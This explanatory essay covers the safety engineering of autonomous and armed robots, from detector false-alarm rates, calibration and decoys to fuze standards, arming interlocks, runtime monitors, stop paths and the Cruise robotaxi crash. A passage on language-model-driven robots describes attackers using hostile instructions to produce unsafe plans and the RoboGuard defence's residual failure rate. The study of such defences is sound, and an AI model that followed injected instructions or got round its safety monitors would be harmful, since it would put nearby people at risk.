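Human review also failed to prevent a false alarm at a Florida middle school. Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that software from ZeroEyes mistook a student's clarinet for a gun. Analysts at the company are supposed to confirm each detection before they alert anyone, but the school still went into lockdown.

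### Error rates outside the laboratory

Few operators of armed systems publish error rates, so the best public numbers come from scanners and cameras that only alert people. In 2024 New York police tested Evolv weapons scanners at 20 subway stations for 30 days. The 2,749 scans produced 118 false positives (4.29%), according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*. The scanners also found 12 knives, some of which may have been legal, and no guns. Even if every knife counts as a correct alarm, about nine in ten alarms were false. The trial could not measure how often the scanners miss a gun, because nobody knows whether any passenger carried one past them.

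Live facial recognition has much lower false-positive rates. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports that London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and recorded 10 false alerts, or about one in 300,000. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that a separate trial on London's railways scanned more than 500,000 faces, produced one false match and led directly to no arrests. The only match in these figures was therefore false, even though the rail system misidentified very few passers-by.

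Error rates also depend on how officers use the system. Computer Weekly reported on laboratory tests of an earlier version of such software, run at a threshold of 0.6 on a scale from zero to one. One face in 60,000 wrongly matched a watchlist of 1,000 people, and the rate rose tenfold, to one in 6,000, with a watchlist of 10,000. The Metropolitan Police's watchlist holds about 17,000 people, so scaling up the laboratory rate would predict roughly 850 false alerts among three million faces, but the police reported 10. The published figures don't explain the gap. The police may use a higher threshold or better software, or the laboratory pictures may have been harder.

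The public evidence on gun-detection cameras is weaker. Under 1% of Omnilert's alerts in Baltimore County required the police, but this does not give a false-positive rate, since a toy or a police officer's pistol might also need no response. Misses are even harder to count. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another at Antioch High School in Nashville while Omnilert was running there. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company said the gun never came into view of the cameras running its software. If so, no alert threshold would have caught it. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told the magazine that the algorithms work well scientifically but that nobody yet knows how well they work in real use. In November 2026 a Pennsylvania school that was helping to train another detector, Wi-AI, switched it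 off because it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

For military systems, the public figures are fewer and older. Maven, a US system that finds and ranks possible targets, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. Air Force Times takes these figures from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so they may not describe the current system. They also combine missed targets with false ones, while the threshold rule requires a separate rate for each.

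### When the machine's score is wrong

The threshold rule requires a probability, but most recognition software produces only a score between zero and one. The score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right, so nine in ten objects scored at 0.9 should be real threats. Engineers check this by grouping labelled test cases by score and counting the real threats in each group. If only 70% of the objects scored at 0.9 are threats, they can correct the scale.

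A US Air Force experiment shows how far a program's confidence can exceed its accuracy. The Air Force gave a target-recognition program images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported in 2021 that, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, the program was right about 25% of the time after the change but was 90% confident. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. Suppose a weapon had used that score and fired at a threshold of 0.9, which is appropriate if a wrong shot is nine times as harmful as failing to fire at a real target. It would have fired at objects that had about a 0.25 probability of being real targets. If failing to fire at a real target counts as 1 unit of harm, the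 expected harm of each shot would have been 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, compared with 0.25 for holding fire.

Calibration can fail even if the sensor and the objects stay the same. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on a test range where half the objects are threats, and a score of 0.99 there means a 99% chance that the object is a threat. If they move the detector to the crowd of 10,000 people, where only one person in 1,000 is a threat, the same score means about a 9% chance. Engineers can easily correct for this if they know the new base rate, but in a war or on a city street they usually have to guess it.

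### Unfamiliar inputs

A classifier trained only on tanks and lorries will label a combine harvester as one or the other unless it has a way to detect that the harvester is neither. Engineers call an input out-of-distribution when it differs significantly from the training data. An out-of-distribution detector scores each input by how unfamiliar it is. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) explains the usual measure of how well a detector works, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen unfamiliar image a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

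*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses an older method called OpenMax as a baseline for detecting unfamiliar images. On a classifier of small everyday photographs, OpenMax scored an average of 89% across six sets of unfamiliar images. But when set to judge 95% of one group correctly, whether familiar or unfamiliar images, it misjudged about 34% of the other group. The error was 23% for handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs, and 48% for photographs of other everyday things. Unfamiliar objects that closely resemble known ones are the hardest to notice, and a weapon is also most likely to mistake them for targets. The paper's new method has steadier results on average, though it isn't the best on every set.

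Choosing a more accurate classifier doesn't reliably make a robot better at recognizing when something is unfamiliar. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image classifiers of the same design, each trained differently, on eight sets of unfamiliar images that ranged from near matches to artificial patterns. How well a model classified familiar images did not reliably predict how well it spotted unfamiliar ones. A buyer who sees only the accuracy score for known targets therefore learns little about how the weapon will respond to anything else.

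Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found a more specific weakness. They labelled the colours of stray objects and marks in 11,355 images from three public collections, including one of skin conditions. With the marks that were hardest to detect, the detectors usually did better if a mark resembled the part of the picture the classifier relied on, for example in colour, and worse if it didn't. The researchers also swapped the colours in copies of the images to rule out a quirk of the collections. If the effect carries over to weapons, a detector might overlook something odd in the scene because it looks unlike a target. None of these experiments used weapons or battlefield images, so their percentages can't be applied to an armed robot, but they give reason to doubt that a machine will detect when it is in a situation it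 wasn't trained for.

### The option to answer "unsure"

Instead of acting on a possible threat or dismissing it, a robot can abstain by answering "unsure" and passing the case to a person or a slower check. Asking also takes time and attention, a loss written as C_D. Acting is better than asking when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than C_D, and holding back is better than asking when p × C_FN is less than C_D.

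With invented penalties of 99 for wrongly acting, 1 for wrongly holding back and 0.1 for asking, the robot should act only if the probability that an object is a missile is above about 0.999. It should dismiss the object below 0.1 and ask in between. The option to ask therefore raises the threshold for acting, which would otherwise be 0.99. As a missile gets closer, the penalty for asking rises because the answer may come too late. Once that penalty reaches 0.99, the middle range disappears and the robot has a single threshold of 0.99 again.

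*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) applied similar reasoning to robots that act only when their uncertainty is below a cutoff. When the penalty for an error was small compared with the penalty for deferring, the best cutoff was 1.0, which let the robot accept all its own predictions. When the penalty for an error was 20 times as large, the best cutoff fell to 0.236, so the robot deferred often. The user has to supply the penalties, and the calculation assumes that the penalty for deferring is fixed and ignores mistakes by whoever takes over. Deferring can also fail when the reviewers make the right decision, as at Kenwood High School, where the police still came.

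Conformal prediction is a method for deciding when to answer "unsure" that comes with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose engineers have 999 labelled cases that the software did not learn from:

1. For each case, they calculate how badly the software did, as 1 minus the probability that it gave to the correct label.
2. They sort these 999 error scores and take the 990th smallest as the cutoff.
3. For a new object, the software tries both labels, "threat" and "harmless", and keeps each one whose error score would be no higher than the cutoff.
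4. If only "threat" remains, the robot may treat the object as a threat. If both labels remain, or neither does, it answers "unsure".

On average, the labels that remain will include the correct one at least 99% of the time. The only assumption needed to prove this is that the new case and the 999 earlier ones were equally likely to come in any order. The new case's error score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the first 990. This holds even if the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier will leave both labels in place more often.

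The guarantee is weaker than it seems because it limits errors across all cases together, not among the flagged cases alone. In the crowd of 10,000 people, it permits 100 errors, and all 100 could be innocent people whose only label is "threat". Engineers can limit the share of harmless people the software mislabels by calibrating on harmless cases alone, but lowering that share to one in 10,000 takes at least 9,999 such cases. The guarantee also fails when new cases stop resembling the calibration cases. The change of viewing angle in the Air Force program would have broken it, and the method itself would not have detected the change.

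### Deliberate deception

All these calculations assume that errors happen by accident at some rate, but an opponent who finds one input that fools the software can use it repeatedly. A detector that is wrong about 1% of ordinary objects may then be wrong nearly every time it matters, and its test results won't show this. Conformal prediction also fails, because the opponent deliberately picks new cases that differ from the calibration data.

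*Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (Colledanchise, 2021) gives the seemingly harmless example of a security robot that checks that a building's fire extinguishers are in place. Someone has replaced one with a printed picture. Google's image-recognition service labelled the printout "fire extinguisher" with a score of 94%. The service recognised what the picture showed but could not detect that it was a picture.

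Adding a sensor that measures a different property can correct this kind of error. A depth sensor, for example, can detect that a sheet of paper is too flat to be the real object. Ukraine's defence ministry says its long-range drones can tell real equipment from decoys by combining shape, surface texture and heat, but the published account gives no error rates (Euromaidan Press, 2026). However, Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds partly autonomous drones, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. His company leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator.

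Using different kinds of sensors makes a robot harder, though not impossible, to deceive, because a decoy has to imitate several properties at once. How much this helps depends on what the opponent wants. If a robot fires only when two sensors agree, someone who wants to provoke a wrong shot has to fool both, but someone who wants to hide a real threat needs to fool only one. The reverse is true if either sensor alone can trigger the weapon. Requiring agreement therefore suits a robot for which a wrong shot is worse than a missed threat.

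Using different kinds of sensors also cannot correct an error that enters after the sensors, or one that comes from a shared record. On 28 February 2026 an American cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people. The building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, but a wall had separated the two for more than a decade. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had used old intelligence that did not show the school. If that is right, a second sensor confirming that the missile had reached its assigned building would not have revealed that the building was a school.

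### The toy gun

Even if the recognition problem were solved, a robot could still use force by mistake. Colledanchise describes people playing airsoft, a game with replica guns that fire plastic pellets, in an abandoned building. A passer-by reports trespassers, and the police send in a drone before any officers. The drone sees a woman shoot at a man with a rifle, and uses its Taser on her.

The drone was right about nearly everything it could see. The woman aimed something shaped like a rifle at the man and fired, but the drone could not see what she intended. The probability used in the threshold rule is therefore the product of two others, the probability that the drone has recognised the scene correctly and the probability that a person in such a scene means to do serious harm. If the first is 0.99 and the second is 0.3, both invented numbers, the product is 0.297. Perfect recognition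 would raise it only to 0.3.

A detector that could tell replicas from real rifles would help in this building, but it couldn't tell whether someone with a real gun was a threat. A hunter, a plain-clothes officer and someone defending themselves can all hold one. Some of the information the drone lacked was outside the camera's view. The passer-by had reported trespassing, not a shooting, and the other players would probably have been calm. The drone could also have asked what was happening. People make this mistake too, and Colledanchise cites three Swedish police officers who shot dead a disabled man carrying a toy gun.

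Inferring intent from behaviour can also cause errors, because frightened innocent people can behave like guilty ones. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the Kenwood student and three friends have since sued the school system, the police and Omnilert's maker. According to their complaint, an officer told them afterwards, "thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem". If one of them had run, a robot that treated running as a sign of hostile intent would have become more certain of its mistake.

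## How can a software fault be kept from releasing force?

A classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer, and the software that runs a weapon can send an unintended firing signal. Weapon designers therefore separate the software from the explosive with barriers that work even when the software is wrong. The oldest barriers are in the fuze, the part of a shell, bomb or missile that sets off the explosive. American guidance for armed robots still refers designers to the fuze standards.

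### Two signs of a real launch

A fuze must keep the explosive from going off in storage, in handling and beside the crew, and must then set it off at the target. Arming is the change from the safe state to one in which the fuze can set off the explosive. Redington (2024) explains in *Proving Fuze Safety* that fuzes up to the First World War mostly had one safety mechanism, and their warheads were prone to going off by accident. In the Second World War, fuzes began to require two independent conditions before arming. Redington, a US Army fuze engineer, says that most of the safety requirements exist because soldiers and civilians were killed.

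The American rule is now in a military standard, MIL-STD-1316. Revision E, which Integrated Publishing reproduces, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming. The stimuli that remove them must come from different physical environments, and at least one feature must respond to something that happens only once the munition is moving. In a spinning artillery shell, for example, the jolt of firing can release one lock and the spin the other. A dropped shell gets a jolt but hardly spins, so the second lock stays on. The fuze must also delay arming until the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it.

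Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1316E* allows at most one safety failure in a million fuzes before anyone intentionally starts the arming sequence. Between launch and the point where the munition is a safe distance away, it allows at most one premature arming in a thousand. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) counts a fuze that arms too early as a safety failure even if nothing explodes, because any stray stimulus could then set it off. It puts the required reliability at up to 99.5%, which allows about one dud in 200. Designers thus accept far more duds than accidental armings, and setting a firing threshold involves the same kind of judgement about which error is worse.

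Janow (2012), who chaired the US Army's fuze safety board, described a planned revision of the American fuze standard in *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F*. Under the revision, a fuze's safety features should work in isolation from everything else in the munition. If a designer couldn't isolate them, any outside component that helped to remove a safety feature, including software, would count as part of the fuze and have to meet the fuze standard. American designers at the time also had to meet NATO's fuze standard, STANAG 4187, and the revision, which came out in 2017, was meant to absorb NATO's requirements.

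One question in *Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) shows how far this isolation goes. In the proposed design, the missile's guidance computer signals to the fuze that it has measured launch acceleration. The quiz rejects this signal as a basis for arming, partly because the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself. A faulty guidance computer could report a launch that never happened.

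These locks only detect a launch, so they can't prevent a strike on the wrong target. Fowler notes that the safety requirements of MIL-STD-1316 normally don't apply to the part that detects the target. A perfect fuze would not have saved the Tornado in 2003, because the Patriot crew really had launched the missile.

### Counting the software as certain to fail

Engineers estimate the chance of an accident with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that could cause it. If two independent barriers must both fail, their failure probabilities multiply, so each extra barrier lowers the risk. If either of two independent faults with probabilities A and B is enough, the combined probability is A + B − A × B. Two independent routes to an accidental release, each with a hypothetical 1% chance, give a total of 1.99%, so each extra route around the barriers raises the risk. The principal's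 phone call at Kenwood High School was such a route.

Software is hard to include in such a tree because nobody has a good figure for how often it will fail in a way that matters. Redington reports that the US Army's fuze safety board recommends assuming a failure probability of about 100%. The analyst then looks for a physical barrier that would also have to fail. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that a mechanical block between the detonator and the main charge fails once in a million times. If the software always sends the wrong signal, the risk is 1 × 0.000001, or one in a million. Assuming that the software failed only once in a thousand times would reduce the risk to one in a billion, but nobody could check that assumption. Redington thinks an analyst whose calculation depends on probabilities below one in a trillion has missed the point of the exercise.

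As with sensors, multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is valid only if the barriers fail independently. Janow gives the example of heat, which can make two components fail at once. Part of Fowler's remedy is to keep the safety device as a separate item with no other functions, since each added function makes a good solution harder to find and distracts from safety.

### Arming and firing a whole robot

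The same approach, applied to drones and to ground and sea robots, appears in the Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). It separates arming from firing:

1. Power stays disconnected from the weapon's firing circuits until as late as possible.
2. The controller, a person or authorised software, takes one action that sends an "arm" message.
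3. The controller takes a second, separate action that sends a "fire" message.
4. The weapon acts only if both messages are valid, carry its own identifier and arrive in the right order.

At least one of the two messages should come from outside the vehicle that carries the weapon. The design should have at least two independent safety features, each of which blocks release. Artificial intelligence should not be able to bypass the arming safety features. A faulty recognition program could then request a shot but could not complete the sequence alone.

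This protection is weaker for a weapon that chooses its target after launch. The department allows the launch to count as authorisation to fire, provided an operator has set or checked the criteria beforehand. With a weapon like the Harpy, the crew takes all its deliberate actions before the weapon has found a target. Requiring two messages therefore protects well against an accidental launch, but hardly at all against a bad choice of target an hour later.

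Blocked firing sectors limit the direction of fire whatever the software commands. The department recommends physical obstructions (hard stops) or limits in the control system (soft stops). A physical stop suits anything that stays in the same place relative to the gun, such as a ship's mast or the neighbouring guns at Lohatla. An aircraft towing a target, as in the Yugiri accident, needs a blocked sector that moves with it, which depends on software and a correct position for the aircraft. The department gives the example of a vehicle that used the wrong no-fire area and shot itself.

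The department also recommends keeping safety software separate from the rest. In its example, a ground vehicle runs its stability checks on a different processor from its navigation software, so that a crash or a strange decision in the navigation software can't stop the checks. The system should store critical data in more than one area of memory and compare the copies before using them. If a machine learns a new behaviour that could affect safety, it should not act on it until someone has validated the change. A programme can depart from any of these recommendations if it documents its reasons and the responsible authority accepts the risk.

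### How much scrutiny the software gets

Some software will always have partial control, so its makers need to know how carefully to check it. Under MIL-STD-882E, the American military's general safety standard, that depends on how much control the software has and how bad the result could be. The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard's full text, explains that it doesn't require a failure probability because each program is written for its own purpose, so there is no history of failures to draw on, as there would be for a type of valve or switch.

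The most severe category covers anything that could kill someone. For that category, the required work depends on the software's control as follows:

| What the software can do | Minimum work when a failure could kill |
|---|---|
| Control dangerous hardware, with no chance for anything else to step in safely | Analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests |
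| Control dangerous hardware, with time for an independent safeguard to step in | The same |
| Issue commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent protections | Analyse the requirements, architecture and design, and run in-depth safety tests |
| Inform an operator, who does not have to act on it to prevent an accident | Analyse the requirements and architecture, and run in-depth safety tests |
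| Nothing that affects safety | None |

A programme that skips the work in the first two rows must record the gap as a high risk. Its manager can then either pay for the work or ask for the risk to be formally accepted, so the requirement makes omissions visible but does not prevent them.

The table gives designers a reason to take authority away from software. If a recognition program loses direct control of the gun and can only issue a command that an independent system must complete, the minimum no longer includes analysing the code. The weakness is that a designer could be tempted to claim the lower category by counting an operator who sees only the program's label as an independent protection.

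MIL-STD-882E also ranks the remedies for a hazard. The first choice is to remove the hazard, followed by reducing it through design, adding protective devices, adding warnings, and finally using signs, procedures and training. For the most severe hazards, the standard advises against relying on the last group alone. The rule protecting the aircraft at the Yugiri exercise was in that group.

The checking builds confidence that the software does what its specification requires, but the specification can be wrong. More careful coding would only have applied the Patriot's overly broad criteria more faithfully. Camacho (2026), in *Why autonomous systems must be assured like weapons systems*, calls such cases functional insufficiencies, in which every component works but the outcome is still unacceptable. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) finds that the military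 standard gives little guidance on specific ways to reduce a risk, and proposes borrowing from a safety standard for cars.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Engineers can check every line of a small program, but they can't check a neural network with millions of learned parameters in the same way. The Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), avoids this problem by leaving the complex part unverified. It combines a complex controller that does the job well most of the time, a simple backup that engineers have verified, and a runtime monitor that selects which of the two is in control. One of Sha's examples was the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a sophisticated main controller and a simpler second one based on the older 747.

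The monitor has to switch to the backup controller while the backup can still succeed. In an invented example, a patrol robot has a top speed of 4 metres a second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and its backup controller only brakes. Stopping from top speed takes 4² ÷ (2 × 2), or 4 metres. If the monitor checks twice a second, the robot can travel another 2 metres before the next check. The monitor must therefore hand over to the backup when an obstacle is 6 metres away, because waiting until 4 metres could be too late. The robot will then stop in time despite any error in the complex controller, as long as the brakes, the distance reading, and the simple monitor and backup programs work.

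ASTM F3269, an American standard for unmanned aircraft, describes placing a safety monitor and one or more predictable recovery functions around a complex function that nobody has fully verified. The Department of Defense cites the standard as one way to build what it calls a deterministic checkpoint, where a person or a predictable program reviews the behaviour the software has chosen and can step in.

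The backup is often to brake for movement and to hold fire for a weapon, though holding fire isn't the safe choice for every weapon in every place.

### A speed limit that shrinks with distance

A monitor that switches between two controllers is abrupt. A control barrier function is a gentler method, which trims a command only as much as safety requires. The engineer first defines a margin h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit. The robot may then use up the margin no faster than this rule allows:

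dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes, and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smaller the margin, the more slowly the robot may use it up. If the robot always follows the rule, h never falls below its starting value multiplied by e^(−αt). That product approaches zero but never becomes negative, so the robot never crosses the limit.

Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a person, so h = distance − 1 m, and α is 1 per second. These values are also invented. At a measured distance of 3 metres, h is 2 metres and the robot may approach at up to 2 metres a second. If its main controller commands 3 metres a second, the filter reduces the command to 2. It leaves a command of 1.2 unchanged. The limit applies to the closing speed, so if the person is walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres a second, the robot may move towards the person at no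 more than 0.5.

If the sensor is wrong and the true distance is 1.5 metres, the real margin is 0.5 metres and the safe speed is only 0.5 metres a second. At 2 metres a second, the robot crosses the limit in a quarter of a second, while its monitor calculates that it is obeying the rule. The mathematics is correct, but its guarantee applies only to the measured distance.

If engineers know the reading could be up to 1.5 metres too long, they can subtract 1.5 metres before calculating the margin, which gives the correct speed limit of 0.5 metres a second. However, this also slows the robot unnecessarily when the reading is accurate. Engineers must also allow for braking distance. With α still at 1, a margin of 3 metres permits 3 metres a second, but a robot that brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 4.5 metres to stop from that speed.

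### What a monitor can measure

Distance, position, time, speed and energy are good quantities for a monitor to check. An instrument can measure each of them without identifying the object, and an engineer can set a numerical limit and test whether the machine stays within it. For example, a gun can have a map of where it may fire, a permission to fire that expires at a set time, and a maximum number of rounds.

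No instrument measures whether the robot is aiming at the right target. A monitor that did this would have to recognise people and objects, which would make it as complex as the software it was supposed to check. Simplex would then lose its main advantage, which depends on the monitor being simple enough to verify.

Some measurable limits help indirectly. If an air-defence gun may engage only objects faster than a certain speed, it can't shoot the slow survey drone near the airbase, whatever its classifier reports, but it also can't shoot slow attack drones. The British inquiry's advice to tighten the Patriot's criteria was a limit of this type, and it would have worked to the extent that Iraqi missiles and friendly aircraft flew differently.

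The best-known attempt to build a monitor for the choice of target is the "ethical governor" of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Arkin proposed it in work for the US Army from 2007 and named it after the device that limits the speed of a steam engine. The governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes lethal force and the weapon. It refuses force by default and permits it only if no rule from the laws of war forbids it and at least one rule, such as an order for that mission, requires it. It then compares weapons and firing positions to reduce harm to bystanders.

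Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan tested the idea in simulation in 2009. In one scenario, modelled on a real decision by American forces in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found a large group of enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked it from firing. The result depended on two inputs that the simulation supplied, the location of the cemetery and the identification of the people as fighters. A simple program can check the location against a map, but a real drone would have had to identify the fighters from images. If it had mistaken mourners in an open field for fighters it had orders to attack, the same rules would have let it fire.

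The governor was therefore an interlock with well-chosen rules, but it depended on target recognition, an unsolved problem that Arkin treated separately. It remains useful as a historical example because it refused force by default and made each rule explicit enough to inspect. No armed force is known to have adopted it.

### Robots run by language models

In many newer robots, a large model turns ordinary-language instructions and camera images into a plan or directly into movements. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) review research on these robots in *Physical AI* and treat safety as a matter for the whole system, with constraints, monitoring, recovery and human takeover around the model. They point out that the robot and its surroundings keep changing while the model computes, so a movement that was right when chosen may be out of date when the robot carries it out. For a weapon, this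 is a reason to repeat the checks at release instead of relying on those made when the software picked the target.

An attacker's instructions can make a language model produce a harmful plan, a fault that older controllers didn't have. Zachary Ravichandran and colleagues addressed this in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025) with a safety layer called RoboGuard. A second language model, which never receives the attacker's instructions, reads general safety rules and the robot's map, and writes specific rules for that place in a formal logic. A conventional program then checks the plan against those rules and changes any part that breaks them. In tests with hostile instructions on unarmed robots, RoboGuard cut the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92% to under 2.5%.

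That is a large improvement, but 2.5% is one in 40, and a fuze is allowed to fail only once in a million. An attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 2.5% chance of success, at least one of 40 attempts would succeed about 64% of the time. Only the second part of RoboGuard resembles the verified half of Simplex, because the first part still relies on a language model to interpret "keep away from people" in a particular building.

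*Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2025), by Lukas Brunke and colleagues, divides the work in a similar way. A language model lists conditions that a geometric check would miss, such as not carrying a cup of water over a laptop, and a barrier function keeps the robot arm within them. The barrier function reliably keeps the cup out of the space above the laptop, but it depends on learned software to put the laptop on the list and to find it in the camera image.

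Camacho, who works for a company that sells software-testing tools, recommends checking both the inputs and outputs of models in military systems. The input checks reject missing or corrupted sensor data, and the output checks test the model's output against confidence limits and authorised actions. Camacho also recommends running several models in parallel and comparing their answers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.

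### Twenty-seven versions of one program

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986, using a program that decided from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Students at two American universities worked separately to write 27 versions from the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment, and Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

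Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, when independent errors would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The students had found the same parts of the problem difficult, and although they had not copied one another, their different mistakes there caused failures on the same inputs.

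Some researchers who favoured separate versions criticised the experiment, arguing among other things that students working under a stricter process would have made fewer related errors. Even with those errors, voting reduced failures. From the published counts, a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while a majority vote among three versions failed on about 37, a roughly 19-fold improvement. If the errors had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one input in a million, so the actual failure rate was more than 30 times what simple multiplication predicts.

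The mechanism probably also applies to today's recognition software, although the number 27 has no special meaning there. Two neural networks trained on similar pictures are likely to make errors on the same pictures. A mechanical stop on the gun doesn't use pictures at all, so a crude barrier that works differently can add more protection than another good program.

### Valid commands, and a stop that still works

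All these barriers depend on the "arm" and "fire" messages coming from the right person. Hall warns that a successful cyber-attack could disable an autonomous weapon or, at worst, take control of it. The usual defence is authentication. Commonly, the sender and the weapon share a secret key, which the sender uses to calculate a short code from the message. The weapon repeats the calculation, and the codes won't match if someone has altered the message or sent it without the key. A counter or a time in the message lets the weapon reject a genuine order that an enemy has recorded and sent again.

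The Department of Defense adds that a system should reject even a genuine command that makes no sense in the system's current state, such as an order to fire during maintenance. The system should then report the problem and either do nothing or go to a safe state. Permission to attack a target should expire after a time suited to the mission, so that a drone that regains contact doesn't act on an old order.

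Together, these checks allow force only when every condition is clearly confirmed. A missing reading, a late message or a crashed program counts as a failed check. A well-built system therefore rules out what happened on the Gettysburg, where missing information added to the case for firing.

Authentication confirms who sent an order, so it cannot stop an unwise order from an authorized sender. The officer on the Yugiri who gave the order too early had the authority to give it, so even a perfect check of the sender would have accepted it.

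A stop command should bypass the gate that controls firing. Otherwise, a fault that blocked firing could also block stopping, and the weapon might continue with an order it had already accepted. The department recommends an abort function separate from the AI software, possibly with its own communication path, so that one failure doesn't disable both. An operator should always be able to withdraw the machine's authority to act on its own.

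But an enemy who could send a stop command could switch off a ship's defences, so the department also asks designers to secure the abort path against outsiders. It gives the example of a stop switch that requires two actions in a fixed order, so that nobody triggers it by accident, and asks for a layout that lets the operator complete both in time. A security robot can have a large red button that any bystander may press, because a needless stop does little harm, but on a warship it makes sense to limit the button to the crew.

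## What should the robot do when it loses contact, confidence or a component?

A stop command helps only while someone can send it and the robot can carry it out. If the radio link drops, a sensor fails or the classifier cannot identify what is in front of it, the robot uses a response that its designers chose in advance. Each of the usual responses can hurt someone in some circumstances.

| Safe state | What must still work | Hazard it creates |
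|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Very little, if the weapon needs a signal to fire | A real attack gets through |
| Stop moving | Brakes | The machine blocks a road or pins someone it has hit |
| Retreat | Steering, position and a view of the route | It may run into people on the way and leaves a gap in the defence |
| Ask a person | The link, the display and someone free to answer | The answer comes late, or rests on the same faulty picture |
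| Disarm | A lock or switch that the fault has not damaged | The defence is gone until someone re-arms it, and any explosive is still there |
| Self-destruct | The fuze and a correct position | Blast and fragments hit whatever is nearby |

A safe state will fail if it depends on an ability that the fault has removed. A robot whose camera has failed can still hold fire, but it can't safely drive home. Designers therefore order the fallbacks so that each needs less than the one before it. A patrol robot might first call a guard, then retreat if nobody answers, and stop where it is if it can no longer see the route.

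If the classifier is unsure about only one object, the robot needs a narrower response than it would for a lost component. It can hold fire on that object, ask a person about it and keep watching everything else. If most objects become unfamiliar within a few minutes, the cause is more likely a dirty lens, a failing sensor or a place outside the robot's operating limits, and the robot should respond as it would to a lost component. Asking too often tires the people who answer, but Gao and colleagues note that a robot that needs less help is not always safer, because withholding necessary help can undermine safety.

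### The car that pulled over

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked too late, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

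*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. The car's software classified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", here a stop at the roadside. It began moving again about a twentieth of a second after stopping. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving towards the kerb.

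Exponent, an engineering consultancy, found three errors that led the car to drive on, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her and was wrong about its own location. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

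A much cruder check ended the dragging. The woman's body was resisting the car's motion, which made the left front wheel spin. The car detected the wheel slip and slowed to a stop. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres). The check didn't need any information about what was under the car, and a simple runtime monitor has the same advantage. But the car's second stop left the woman pinned, with a tyre on at least one of her legs.

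Pulling over is a reasonable default for many faults, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. Cruise was already in dispute with the city over cars that held up traffic and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman points out that a "minimal risk condition" is a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash and that, despite the name, the remaining risk need not be the lowest available.

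Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from the remote staff to move again. It had tracked the woman until another vehicle hit her a few feet away, and it last classified her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before its own impact. If the tracking software loses a person just before a collision, they are most likely under or against the car. An armed robot that has bumped into something has the same reason to stay where it is until someone has checked, unless staying is clearly more dangerous.

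Staying still is harder for a robot with legs than for one with wheels. A wheeled robot can hold its position with the power off if springs lock its brakes. Many legged robots stay upright only by constantly adjusting their joints, so one that freezes in mid-stride or loses power to its motors can fall on whoever is beside it. A weapon mounted on it would swing round as it fell.

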